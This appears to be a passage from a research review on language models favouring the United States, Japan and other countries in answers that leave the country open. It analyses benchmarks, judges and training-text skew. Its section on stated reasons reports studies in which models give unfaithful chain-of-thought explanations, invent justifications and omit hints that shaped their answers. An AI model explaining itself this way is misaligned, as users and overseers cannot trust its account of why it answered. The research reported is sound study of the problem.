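Sathyanathan and colleagues then read 240 replies in which two of the models had supported false claims. In 43% of them the model had presented evidence selectively or misrepresented it, while about 12% contained outright fabrication, almost always after a request for an article. If explanations for a choice of country follow the same pattern, most of the bad ones will resemble the reply about enzymes rather than the one about ice. The pattern may not carry over, because the users in that study asserted something false. The statement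 about potassium is true, and the only false assumption is that it is more likely to hold in one country than in another. The country prompt also requires a single answer, which rules out objecting to that assumption.

A model's response may include the caveat that the answer depends on location and still use the model's default country. In an example from Mor-Lan and colleagues, the prompt asked in Korean for an international phone code. The response noted that the code depended on the location, then listed the American code among its examples.

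### Stated reasons and actual causes

A model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Much of the research on faithfulness goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who reordered multiple-choice options to bias models towards one of them. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the favoured option and never mentioned the reordering. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers. The same could happen with a list of countries. If Falcon-7B chose Iran because it came first, an explanation about Iran's soil or climate would leave out the real cause.

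Newer models show the same fault. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, added hints about the answer, some deliberately wrong, to test questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning models may still be an improvement, since *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three of them were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That comparison used only one kind of hint, a user's suggested answer.

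Planted clues are artificial, so the most relevant evidence comes from ordinary questions, many of them about geography. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. They collected ten replies to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model did far worse on one question than the other and its errors matched its general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type.

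Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and gave as its reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 replies. One of these replies gave as its reason that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Other models gave the same film different release dates to fit their answers.

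The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. Stronger models therefore produce far fewer unfaithful pairs, though more reasoning did not always help. With the short budget, Claude declined to answer some questions because it lacked information, but with a budget about 60 times as long, it invented reasons to say yes or no. Letting models answer "N/A" slightly reduced unfaithfulness in most of them but did not eliminate it, so adding "everywhere" to the list of countries might not prevent every bad explanation.

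Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question may instead change which facts a model recalls, and that those facts may genuinely lead to a different answer. But they could partly detect the lean towards yes or no in the models' internal states before any reasoning began. This fits what *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls a pre-committed answer, one fixed before the model writes its reasoning.

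A simple way to check whether a model chose its answer before reasoning is to cut the reasoning short. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) did this by stopping the chain of thought after each sentence and asking for the answer. If the later sentences no longer changed the answer, the model had probably written them to fit it. The same test on the potassium question would show whether the model had settled on a country before giving its first reason.

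The strength of a model's initial preference probably also affects how reliable its explanation is. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning was more common when the model's initial belief was weak, and that strong beliefs tended to survive the reasoning unchanged. A universal fact gives a model little basis for a strong belief about any country, so explanations of these choices may be especially unreliable.

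### Evidence from cultural questions

No published study appears to have rated the accuracy of the reasons models give for tying universal facts to countries. Some work on cultural questions comes close. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) showed models pictures of things such as thermometers and asked for a reading in units that would suit the user, then asked in a separate prompt where the user came from. With no clues, the models mostly said they didn't know. The country they named most often was the United States, and one Qwen model named it 94% of the time.

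Their choice of units did not match this guess. They mostly answered in metric units, which Americans seldom use for temperature or distance, but gave prices in dollars. The explanation "I assumed the user was American" would therefore be convincing for the prices but wrong for the temperatures. The models never had to justify their units, so this does not test their explanations directly, but it shows that the country a model names may not be the one its answer was based on.

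*CulTrace* (2025) examined the 32 layers, or successive stages of computation, of a Llama model as it answered questions about named countries. Wrong or neighbouring cultures tended to appear in earlier layers than the right one, which first appeared around layer 13 for the United States and layer 22 for Algeria. A reply that gives only the final answer and a reason does not show these earlier cultures. Fewer studies compare the reasoning that models write out. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) compared one model's reasoning in English, Chinese and Hindi, but it used only four handwritten cultural questions in all three languages.

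### Step-by-step reasoning and self-feedback

Shen and colleagues suggested two remedies: asking the model to reason step by step and having it criticise its own answer. Researchers have since tried both on cultural questions, though apparently not on questions that ask the model to choose a country for a universal fact.

Miao and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning worked well when the conversation contained clues about the user. After one clue, such as the name of a French shop, the best models identified the country about 80% of the time but used the right units much less often. Ordinary reasoning narrowed this gap, and telling the models to work out the country before answering closed it in the strongest ones. Smaller models still lagged.

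Step-by-step prompting can also lower scores if the token limit is too low. In *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025), it cut one model's score on cultural image questions from 95% to 30% under a fixed limit, and raising the limit improved results greatly. Shen and colleagues capped replies at 72 tokens, roughly 50 English words, so adding "think step by step" to their prompt could have made the results worse.

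Self-feedback has had a smaller effect. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small models on stories about etiquette in 75 countries. Each model judged whether the behaviour was acceptable, wrote a rationale and then judged again. Accuracy rose by about two percentage points on average. Giving the models the relevant local rule had already raised it by about 18 points, which suggests that missing information was a bigger problem than a lack of reflection. In most pairings, debate between two different models did better than self-feedback when a larger model settled their disagreements.

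Better reasoning can reach the right answer in all these tasks. For a universal fact, however, reasoning can at most show that the five countries tie, and a model that must still name one can rely only on its prior. The skew could therefore persist even when the reasoning is sound, unless the model is free to answer "everywhere". An instruction to infer the user's country first might make the skew worse, because without clues the model tends to infer the United States. Self-feedback carries a similar risk, since a model that rereads its own invented reason has new text supporting its first choice.

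### Why a reason can hide the skew

A plausible reason can make the skew harder to notice. A bare reply that plants need potassium in the United States looks odd, and a user might well wonder about other countries. Adding a sentence about American farming gives the user something else to check, and that sentence may be true. The skew is also a pattern over hundreds of answers, which seem unrelated if each comes with its own reason, such as soil for one and climate for another. An absurd reason, like the one about ice, probably makes users more suspicious.

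Giving reasons could plausibly make people more likely to accept a skewed answer, but this has not been tested. Sathyanathan and colleagues thought the reasoning models' replies looked more confident and persuasive, but they did not measure what users believed. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same skewed answers with and without reasons, then asking whether another country would have been just as good an answer.

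## Tests with questions that leave the country open

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, asked ChatGPT in eleven languages to list ten items of various kinds, such as public holidays, songs and mountains. ChatGPT listed Thanksgiving as a holiday in both Chinese and Arabic. On average, 7.3 of the ten items listed in English belonged to the culture of the language, compared with 1.4 in the other languages.

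Questions like these don't restrict answers to a fixed list of countries, but they are harder to score. A response may mention several countries or none, or give only a fact like "911" that the scorer has to match to a country. Researchers have handled this in different ways and reached different conclusions about which country models favour.

### LocQA and the US bias score

The question about emergency numbers comes from LocQA, a test by Mor-Lan and colleagues. It has 44 questions in 12 languages, with answers for 49 locales: 20 for Spanish, seven each for English and French, and one to three for each of the other languages. Bilingual annotators translated the questions and looked up the answers. They had to avoid wording that indicated a country, so the Hebrew version uses a general word for parliament instead of "Knesset", which would point to Israel. The 32 models, including GPT-5.1,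 Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, received only the question, without instructions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each response by which of the local answers it gave and whether it gave the American one.

Written out in full for a language *L*, the US bias score is

$$B_{US} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\mathbb{I}\big(A_{US}\in M(q,L)\big) - \frac{1}{|Q|\,|C_L|}\sum_{q,\,c\in C_L}\mathbb{I}\big(A_{US}=A(q,c)\big)$$

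Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $M(q,L)$ is the model's response to question $q$ in language $L$, $C_L$ is the set of locales for that language, and $A(q,c)$ is the correct answer in locale $c$. $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The left-hand term is the share of responses that include the American answer. The right-hand term is the share of locales for which the American answer is correct, averaged over the questions.

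Indonesia's legal drinking age is 21, as in the United States, so "21" may be the right answer when the question is asked in Indonesian. Averaged over the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with an expected 26%, for an average score of 0.24. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

In the left-hand term, a response counts in full if it includes the American answer anywhere, even in a long list, but in the right-hand term the American answer counts only for the fraction of locales it fits. If a model answered the Spanish question by correctly listing the emergency number of all 20 locales, the response would include 911 and score 1 on the left, while the right-hand term would be the fraction of the 20 that use 911. The most complete answer possible would therefore raise the bias score. This can't happen in Italian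 or Hebrew, which have one locale each. The 0.24 is best read as a measure of how often unrequested American answers appear, which is broader than how often a model assumes the user is American.

Vague responses lower a model's US bias score. The judge found neither a valid local answer nor the American one in 18.2% of responses, with a range of 5% to 51% across models. Models that gave concrete answers more often also had higher US bias scores (correlation 0.80). The ranking of the models stayed similar when Mor-Lan and colleagues left out the responses without a usable answer. Vagueness therefore doesn't create the bias, but it probably explains some of the difference in scores between models.

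### How American answers enter a response

Mor-Lan and colleagues sort the American answers by what they do to the local one. The percentages are averages over the models.

| Category | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: the American answer replaces the local one | 6.5% | To a French question about when the constitution was signed, the model gives 17 September 1787 |
| Intrusion: the American answer appears beside the local one | 17.5% | To a Korean question about the international phone code, the model gives +82 for Korea and adds +1 and +81 |
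| Selection: the model picks the American answer where it is valid for some locales | 8.7% | To a Spanish question about the emergency number, the model gives 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number |
| Framing: the model uses the United States as a point of comparison | 1.4% | To a Spanish question about how many forms verbs have, the model describes Spanish and then English for comparison |

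Coincidences such as the Indonesian drinking age go into a fifth category, valid overlap.

Erasure and intrusion together account for 24% of responses, which is also the average gap between observed and expected American answers. Nearly three quarters of these responses are intrusions, which are usually harmless. For example, someone in Seoul who asks for a phone code gets the right one plus two they don't need. Erasure is much worse for the user, and missing knowledge can't explain all of it, since the stronger models give the correct local answer more than 70% of the time once the prompt names the country. Its harm depends on the wording. A reader in Lyon would see the mistake in the French response at once because it named the United States Constitution, but an answer of just "911" wouldn't show someone in Madrid that the number is American.

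Selection is the hardest category to judge. LocQA reasonably counts the United States as one of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales, because tens of millions of people there speak Spanish. Mexico and the United States both use 911 as their emergency number, so a model's answer of 911 could reflect either country. The framing example raises a different problem, since a comparison with English could refer to Britain or Australia as much as to the United States.

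### Countries that share a language

LocQA's other measure, regional bias, is the lift defined earlier, calculated separately within each language. An answer shared by several countries counts towards all of them. Among Spanish-speaking locales, models over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they over-represented France and under-represented Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In English, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa all had a lift below 1.

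Mor-Lan and colleagues then compared each locale's average lift with the number of people there who speak the language. A straight line through the raw numbers explained 14% of the variation (an R² of 0.14), while a line through their logarithms explained 41%. The fitted line has the form

$$B_R(c) \approx a + 0.19\,\log_{10} N_c$$

where $N_c$ is the number of speakers in locale *c* and *a* is a constant. Ten times as many speakers adds 0.19 to the lift.

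The slope is very gentle. Mexico has about twelve times as many people as Honduras, but the line puts its lift only about 0.2 higher, for example at 1.1 against 0.9. Models following this line would favour Mexico over Honduras by about 1.2 to 1, whereas answers in proportion to population would favour it by 12 to 1. Honduras therefore gets less than the equal share LocQA uses as its standard, but far more than a share based on population. The true preference for Mexico may be larger than the lift suggests, because a Mexican answer also counts for Honduras whenever it is correct there.

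Mor-Lan and colleagues describe the models as "demographic probability engines", which is a fairly bold interpretation. The logarithm of population leaves 59% of the variation unexplained, and populous countries also tend to have more newspapers, websites and government documents, any of which could be the real cause. Because the reported fits use population alone, they can't separate these explanations.

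### CROQ and the lead of Japan

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues built CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions), a test of 1,320 questions about customs and institutions in general, with 20 on each of 66 subjects. Examples include "What traditional dances exist?" and "What rivers influence settlements?" GPT-5.1 drafted the questions, and the researchers removed repetitions and accidental mentions of places. They then produced versions in 24 languages, including Basque, Hausa and Assamese. Each prompt adds "in region/place" to the question and ends with "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." GPT-4o mini extracted up to five places from each response.

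Most responses named a country where the language of the question is official, though the share ranged from 43% to 78% depending on the model. By language, the share was lowest in English (31%) and highest in Assamese (83%). Responses named a wider range of countries in languages with more text in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

The table shows how often each model mentioned Japan and the United States, leaving out Japan for questions in Japanese and the United States for questions in English. Each model answered 31,680 questions.

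| Model | Own country (%) | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 811 | 944 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65 | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Command R | 43 | 936 | 2,064 |
| Magistral Small | 73 | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71 | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69 | 2,104 | 1,006 |

Japan comes first for five models and the United States for two, and they tie for Gemini. India, China and France come next, with noticeably fewer mentions. The paper's title overstates the result by describing all language models as "obsessed" with Japanese culture. Japan's mentions in the table total 13,261, or about 5% of all responses, and the American total is just under 4%.

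Japan received more mentions than the United States even in English, 2,893 to 2,028, so its lead does not come from the table's exclusion of each country's own language. That exclusion removes all the United States' English mentions but keeps Japan's, which outnumber its mentions in every other language except Japanese.

The results are more mixed in the 22 languages other than English and Japanese. Japan leads the United States overall by 10,368 mentions to 8,782, but each country leads in 11 languages. Japan is well ahead in Chinese and Russian, which together account for most of its margin, and also leads in Spanish, French and German. The United States leads in Korean, Persian and Swahili, among others. Models therefore do not favour Japan in every language, though their preference for it in English is large and hard to explain away.

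### Prompts that invite a list

Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, let the models name any number of countries. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o 35 English prompts that named no country, such as "My friend is a chef, what dishes can I recommend to them?" There were five prompts each on food, festivals, clothing, landmarks, historical events, athletes and sports teams. They had collected examples of each subject from 29 countries, and for each country they recorded the fraction of responses that contained something from it. One response can count for several countries, so these fractions don't add up to 1.

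The United States was the outlier for both models. It averaged 0.63 for Gemini, with Argentina second at 0.37, and 0.53 for GPT-4o, with China second at 0.42. Japan scored only 0.15 for Gemini and 0.22 for GPT-4o.

These scores depend heavily on what is in the collection, and some are hard to believe. In Gemini's responses about festivals, Canada scores 0.76 while Spain and South Korea score 0, probably because the Canadian list includes widely shared holidays such as Christmas and the Spanish list has gaps. If so, a fuller list of American items would also raise the American score. The published scores for GPT-4o must also contain a copying error, because the figures for historical events are identical to those for clothing in all 29 countries. Without historical events, the United States averages 0.58 and China 0.45, so the United States still leads.

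Other studies with no country in the prompt mostly had similar results. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that models "default overwhelmingly to Anglophone cultures", a wider group than the United States alone. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) had less clear results when it compared metaphors a model wrote for no particular culture with metaphors it wrote for named ones. For time and death, the metaphors for no particular culture were closer to the American ones than to some of the others, but for success they were sometimes closer to those of another culture.

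Invented prompts can't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations, so *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used English questions that real people had asked chatbots. About 9% of responses from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite assumed American laws, institutions or norms, and giving the models web search did not lower the overall rate. This rate isn't comparable with LocQA's much higher figure, because every LocQA question was written so that its answer depends on place or language. Many real questions, such as one about foods high in protein, can be answered without assuming a country.

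### Why the studies disagree about the leading country

LocQA could not have found a preference for Japan, because its judge looks only for valid local answers and the American one. For example, the Korean response about phone codes included both Japan's code and the American one, but only the American code counted as an intrusion. LocQA therefore shows that American answers turn up far more often than coincidence would explain, but not that they turn up more often than Japanese, British or Chinese ones.

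The conflict between CROQ and the study by Stepanyan and colleagues is more interesting because both could have found either country. Language doesn't explain it, since Stepanyan and colleagues asked in English and Japan also led in CROQ when the questions were in English. The number of countries named in each response might explain it. Suppose a model ranks Japan first for 40% of questions, various other countries first for the rest, and the United States second every time. If each response names only one country, Japan leads with 40% of the answers and the United States gets none. If each response names three, the United States leads because it appears in every response. No one has checked whether real models rank countries this way, but the example shows that the two results need not contradict each other.

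The choice of models may also matter. Neither GPT-4o mini nor Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Japan in CROQ, and Stepanyan and colleagues tested larger relatives of these two models. They tested no models from the Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek families, which gave Japan its biggest leads in CROQ.

Another explanation, which is interpretation, is that people want different things when they ask these questions. Someone who asks for the emergency number wants the one for where they are, so the model has to guess their location. Someone who asks about traditional dances and tells the model to choose the place wants an example. A country that seems ordinary is a natural guess for a user's location but a dull example. Japan makes a better example because it is very well documented and visibly different from the English-speaking countries. On this view, a single model could easily default to the United States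 when guessing where a user lives and favour Japan when choosing an example.

*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) offers some support for the idea that the favoured country depends on the kind of example requested. It asked people and models to pick a successful country and write about it. Depending on the model, between 57% and 100% of the choices were Asian countries, compared with 47% of people's choices. The models had no general preference for Asia, since every model named a smaller share of Asian swimmers than people did when asked to name ten Olympic swimmers. A proper test would check whether the same models favour different countries on the same subject when the question leaves the country unstated and when it asks them to choose one. For instance, researchers could ask "When do schools open?" and then "Describe the school day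 in a country of your choice".

### Differences between subjects

LocQA's results vary a good deal by subject. The last column below is calculated from the published figures by dividing the US bias score by the subject's highest possible score, which is 1 minus the expected share.

| Subject | Observed American answers (%) | Expected (%) | US bias score | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 40.6 | 10.3 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
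| Language | 68.8 | 45.5 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Holidays and calendar | 66.6 | 47.2 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Leisure and culture | 38.2 | 31.1 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Law | 58.9 | 53.8 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The American default is strongest for language and for state and country, which covers topics such as currencies, electric plugs and elections. It is weakest for law and for leisure and culture. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that the American default does not extend to culturally grounded topics, but the leisure and culture category is weak evidence for this because it has only three questions. The questions are about whether the national football team has won the World Cup, how many children the average family has and what the retirement age is, and only the first has much to do with leisure. Law also has only three questions. Two of them, about jaywalking and pepper spray, have yes-or-no answers, so the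 American answer is often right by coincidence and the score has less room to rise.

The result for language should be interpreted differently. The American answer to a question such as "What is the longest word in the dictionary?" is an English word. A model that gives an English word to someone writing in German is defaulting to English, and the answer isn't specific to the United States.

In CROQ, the United States overtakes Japan on geography and the economy, while Japan drops to third or fourth on politics and history. Other countries stand out on single subjects, such as Greece on beliefs and South Korea on media. Stepanyan and colleagues found sharper differences between subjects. Gemini mentioned American athletes in 96% of its responses about athletes but nothing American in its responses about clothing.

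These results are thin evidence for a general rule that models answer with the United States on institutions and markets and with other countries on customs. LocQA has almost nothing on the economy, and CROQ's questions about it, such as "What commodity markets exist?", still leave the choice of example to the model. Similar questions also appear under different headings in the two tests. LocQA puts retirement under leisure, while CROQ has a separate subject for labour and employment. The results do support the conclusion that an average over all subjects depends on which subjects the researchers chose and how many questions they wrote about each.

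### What automatic judges can miss

All three main results depend on software to identify which countries a response refers to. For LocQA, Mor-Lan and colleagues compared 80 of the judge's decisions with those of human annotators and found 92% agreement. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, gave almost the same US bias scores, with a correlation of 0.99, although two language models could make the same mistakes. An error rate of 8% matters little for a gap as wide as 50% against 26%. The figures for erasure (6.5% of responses) and framing (1.4%) are only rough estimates, because both are smaller than the error rate. The framing figure is the less reliable of the two, since it is smaller and the two judges agreed least on framing.

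CROQ's judge identified the country correctly in 98% of 264 responses. The check covered only English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, so the judge's accuracy in the other 20 languages is unknown. The researchers used the same responses to choose between three sets of instructions for the judge, so the 98% is probably slightly too high. When the judge also had to identify regions within countries, it was 95% accurate with the chosen instructions and only about 70% accurate with the other two. In *WildSEEK*, the judge missed a quarter of the failures that human annotators had marked, so the true rate of American assumptions is probably somewhat above 9%.

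Some prompts in *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ask for a short text about an everyday scene, such as a person having dinner, without mentioning a nationality. A language model judge has only to pick out the names of dishes, books or songs in the text, and Wikidata, a public database, supplies the country each one comes from. The judge therefore doesn't have to guess the country, but the method misses assumptions that don't involve a named thing, such as a family tipping the waiter 20% and driving home on the right.

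Human readers don't always agree either. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) had one bilingual annotator read 2,520 responses and record which country's rules each relied on. A second person did the same for 150 of those responses and agreed with the first on 83% of them.

### What forcing a choice does

Wang and Suresh's experiment is also the best evidence on how instructions like CROQ's affect the results. They gave seven models 60 short phrases, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese, under three sets of instructions. With no added instructions, the four American-built models relied on American rules in 29% of their English responses. When told to answer "directly and concisely", they did so in 30%. When the models had to give only one answer, the figure rose to 70%, and for the three Chinese-built models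 it rose from 16% to 81%.

Requiring the models to commit to one answer therefore changed their responses a great deal, while asking only for brevity had very little effect. Without that requirement, 35% of the American-built models' English responses had compared several countries and another 35% had kept to general principles. CROQ's prompt includes both kinds of instruction, "Be brief" and "Choose yourself the place", and this evidence suggests that the second matters far more. Some of CROQ's models might have replied that dances differ from country to country if the prompt had allowed it, so its results, like those of the five-country test, are weak evidence about ordinary use. Even with CROQ's prompt, the judge found no place in 15% of Command R's responses, compared with 3% to 8% for the other models.

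Forcing a choice doesn't favour the United States in every language. In Chinese, the American-built models relied on American rules in 0.8% of responses with no added instructions and in none when they had to give one answer. Their use of Chinese rules rose from 43% to 59%. LocQA lets models list several answers, and most of the excess American answers in its results appeared alongside a correct local one. If Mor-Lan and colleagues had asked for a single answer, many of those American answers would probably have disappeared, and the US bias score outside English could well have been lower.

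## What the training text contains and how answers trace back to it

Researchers often blame a skew in a model's answers on its training text. To check this, they need to know how much of that text comes from each country, but one document can belong to several. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Egyptian recipe in Arabic, hosted on a French server at a .com address, which doesn't identify a country. The page's code labels its language as Egyptian Arabic, and its author could be living in Canada. The recipe is French if classified by its server, but Egyptian if classified by its subject or likely readers.

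In 2021, Dodge and colleagues looked up the server locations of pages in C4, a cleaned set of English pages from Common Crawl, and found that the United States hosted far more of the pages than any other country. Server locations partly reflect where companies rent computers, so they are only a rough guide to where people wrote the pages.

### Regions from web addresses

Al Ghussin and colleagues tried to assign a region, usually a country, to every document in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections drawn from Common Crawl that together hold 30.9 billion documents. FineWeb is in English, and FineWeb-2 covers other languages. Their software uses only each document's web address. It first looks for a setting such as "country=ca". Next it checks the address against a table of 1.3 million sites and parts of sites whose regions the researchers had worked out from sample pages. If that fails,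 it looks for hints such as "/en-gb/", and then for country endings such as .de and .fr. It ignores endings such as .tv and .ai, which sites all over the world use.

This assigned a region to 7.92 billion documents, or 25.6%. A label means only that the address has some connection with the region. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared samples of their labels with the server's location and with the country declared in the page's code. Even their most confident labels matched the server's country 21.9% of the time and the declared country 41.4% of the time. In 14.4% of cases, the address, server and declaration pointed to three different countries. Each clue measures something different, so these figures are not error rates, but they show how much a map of the web depends on the clue used.

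British English is the largest combination of language and country, with 1.33 billion documents, about 17% of all those with a region. Oceania has 719 million documents in English. The Caribbean has about 70 million documents, Middle Africa 22 million and Central Asia 20 million, counting both English and each region's main languages. Al Ghussin and colleagues put the difference between regions at more than a hundredfold. Some combinations have very few documents, such as Chichewa in Malawi, with 546.

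This picture depends heavily on how much English the collection includes. An earlier version of the analysis included only about 2% of the English pages, and the Caribbean seemed to lack text on every kind of cultural subject. Once the researchers added the remaining English pages, the Caribbean had enough text on all of them. Labels for small countries should also be treated with caution. About a third of the sampled language and country combinations drew more than half of their documents from a single website. In the 83 cases where one site supplied everything, it was typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations, so the text may not have been written by anyone in the country.

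### American text at .com addresses

Britain's first place is odd, since the United States has about five times as many people. Britain probably ranks first because British sites often use .uk, while American sites mostly use .com and seldom use .us. Common Crawl notes that .com and .net addresses cannot be mapped to a region. In one of its crawls from early 2025, generic endings such as these made up 55% of addresses and country endings 42%. English is also more common on .com sites (67.5%) than on websites in general (49.7%), according to W3Techs (2026), a company that surveys web technology. The FineWeb-CLaR software can't make up for this by reading the page's code. At generic addresses, it ignores settings such as "American English" because server software often inserts them by default.

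Al Ghussin and colleagues added 25.4 billion English documents when they moved from the smaller version to the full one. According to the published totals, only 19% of these received a region, compared with 55% of documents in the smaller version, which was mostly in other languages. That leaves about 20.5 billion added English documents without a region, roughly 15 times as many as all those labelled British. If 7% of them were American, those alone would outnumber all the documents labelled British.

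However, the author of a page with a .com address could be from anywhere. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that the three best-represented sites in Common Crawl are Blogspot, WordPress and Wikipedia, where people from all over the world write. Sites with generic addresses almost certainly contain a great deal of American text, but it's impossible to tell how much from the addresses alone.

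### American and British English

Spelling and vocabulary offer a clue that does not depend on the address. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, collected 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour". For each pair they calculated the American share,

$$P_{\text{AmE}} = \frac{f_{\text{AmE}}}{f_{\text{AmE}} + f_{\text{BrE}}}$$

where each *f* is the number of times a form occurs in a body of text. If "color" occurs 750 times and "colour" 250 times, the American share is 0.75. A second measure, DiAlign, takes phrases of two to five words and compares how common they are in American and British books. It correctly classified 93% of 1,500 news passages from HuffPost and the BBC.

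The table gives the American share in six bodies of pretraining text. The figures for RedPajama and Dolma come from samples.

| Source of text | Spelling (%) | Vocabulary (%) | Phrases, by DiAlign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book Corpus | 87 | 75 | 80 |
| Wikipedia | 73 | 61 | 72 |
| C4 | 75 | 67 | 74 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 77 | 68 | 74 |
| RedPajama | 76 | 66 | 72 |
| Dolma | 77 | 68 | 75 |

American forms lead everywhere, by about three to one in the spelling of web text. This is hard to reconcile with Britain's first place in FineWeb-CLaR unless much of the text without a region follows American conventions.

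Spelling is an imperfect sign of where an author lives. Many people outside the United States learn American spelling or accept what their software suggests. British conventions are common in India, Nigeria, Australia and New Zealand, so the British share covers much more than Britain. Some British publishers also prefer "-ize" to "-ise", which slightly overstates the American share in the spelling figures. The vocabulary figures avoid that problem and show a smaller American share, but American English still leads by at least three to two.

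Text from later training stages has a similar balance. In 21 public datasets for fine-tuning and preference training, Nayeem and Rafiei found 28.9 million words or phrases from their list, of which 76% were American. The share ranged from 65% in Databricks Dolly to 90% in a WizardLM dataset, and averaged 81% in the data on preferences, rewards and safety. They also replaced the American forms in passages with their British equivalents. All ten models they tested assigned lower probabilities to the British versions, even when both versions had the same number of tokens.

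The training text and the models are therefore skewed in the same direction, as they would be if one skew caused the other. But a model can use American spelling, such as "color", in an answer about Kyoto, so these results are better evidence of whose writing conventions a model learned than of which country it will name.

### Languages and subjects

The mix of languages in a model's training text also affects which countries the text covers. Nayeem and Rafiei cite figures of 93% English for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2, one of the models in the country-choice experiment, although only about half of all websites are in English. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each make up less than 0.1% of the pages in a 2026 crawl. The 1.7 billion figure is rough, since the table gives speaker estimates for only seven of the languages.

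In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) examined what the text is about rather than where it comes from. They used a language model to label 860,000 documents from CulturaX, a public multilingual pretraining collection, by whether each had cultural content and which place it described. The model's place labels for English text matched those of human annotators almost perfectly, but its labels for cultural content matched much less often.

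In English, 18.1% of the cultural documents linked to a place were about the United States, followed by India (8.3%), Britain (4.5%), Australia (4.4%) and Canada (3.4%). In Spanish, Spain led with 31.5%, ahead of Mexico (13.5%) and Argentina (12.5%). LocQA found all three among the countries over-represented in Spanish answers. India came first across all languages, but this probably reflects the sampling. Sahu and colleagues took 100,000 English documents and about 10,000 in each other language, so a country with many written languages counted for more than it would in an ordinary training corpus. Image captions are also skewed. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) found that the United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48% of the English captions they could place, compared with 3.8% for all of Africa.

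In English, there is 2.2 times as much cultural text about the United States as about India. Averaged over the eight models in the country-choice experiment, the United States also came up 2.2 times as often as India. The match is probably a coincidence, because the ratio was about 0.5 for Vicuna-7B and over 7 for GPT-4. A model that named countries in proportion to this text would favour the United States, but far less than GPT-4 did.

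Japan's prominence is harder to explain by the amount of text alone. Models named Japan most often in answer to CROQ's English questions, yet it is not among the top five countries in English cultural text. CROQ's questions are specifically about customs, and its models had all been fine-tuned, which may add its own skew. Even so, the amount of English text about a country does not seem to determine how often models choose it as an example.

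### Text that names its country and text that does not

American text can influence a model whether or not it names the United States. Much of it never mentions the country because its readers already know where they are. For example, a safety leaflet for parents in Ohio says to call 911 without adding "in the United States".

When training text names a country, the model becomes more likely to produce that name and to connect it with particular subjects. This matters most when the model has to write a country's name, as in the potassium question. Other text states local facts without naming the country, so the model learns them as if they held everywhere. The effect matters most for questions such as "What is the national emergency phone number?", which the model can answer without naming a country and where it may reproduce the most common answer.

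Reporting bias is the habit of leaving out what readers already know. People seldom write that a banana is yellow, but they do mention when one is green. For the same reason, writers are more likely to name their country when addressing outsiders than people who live there.

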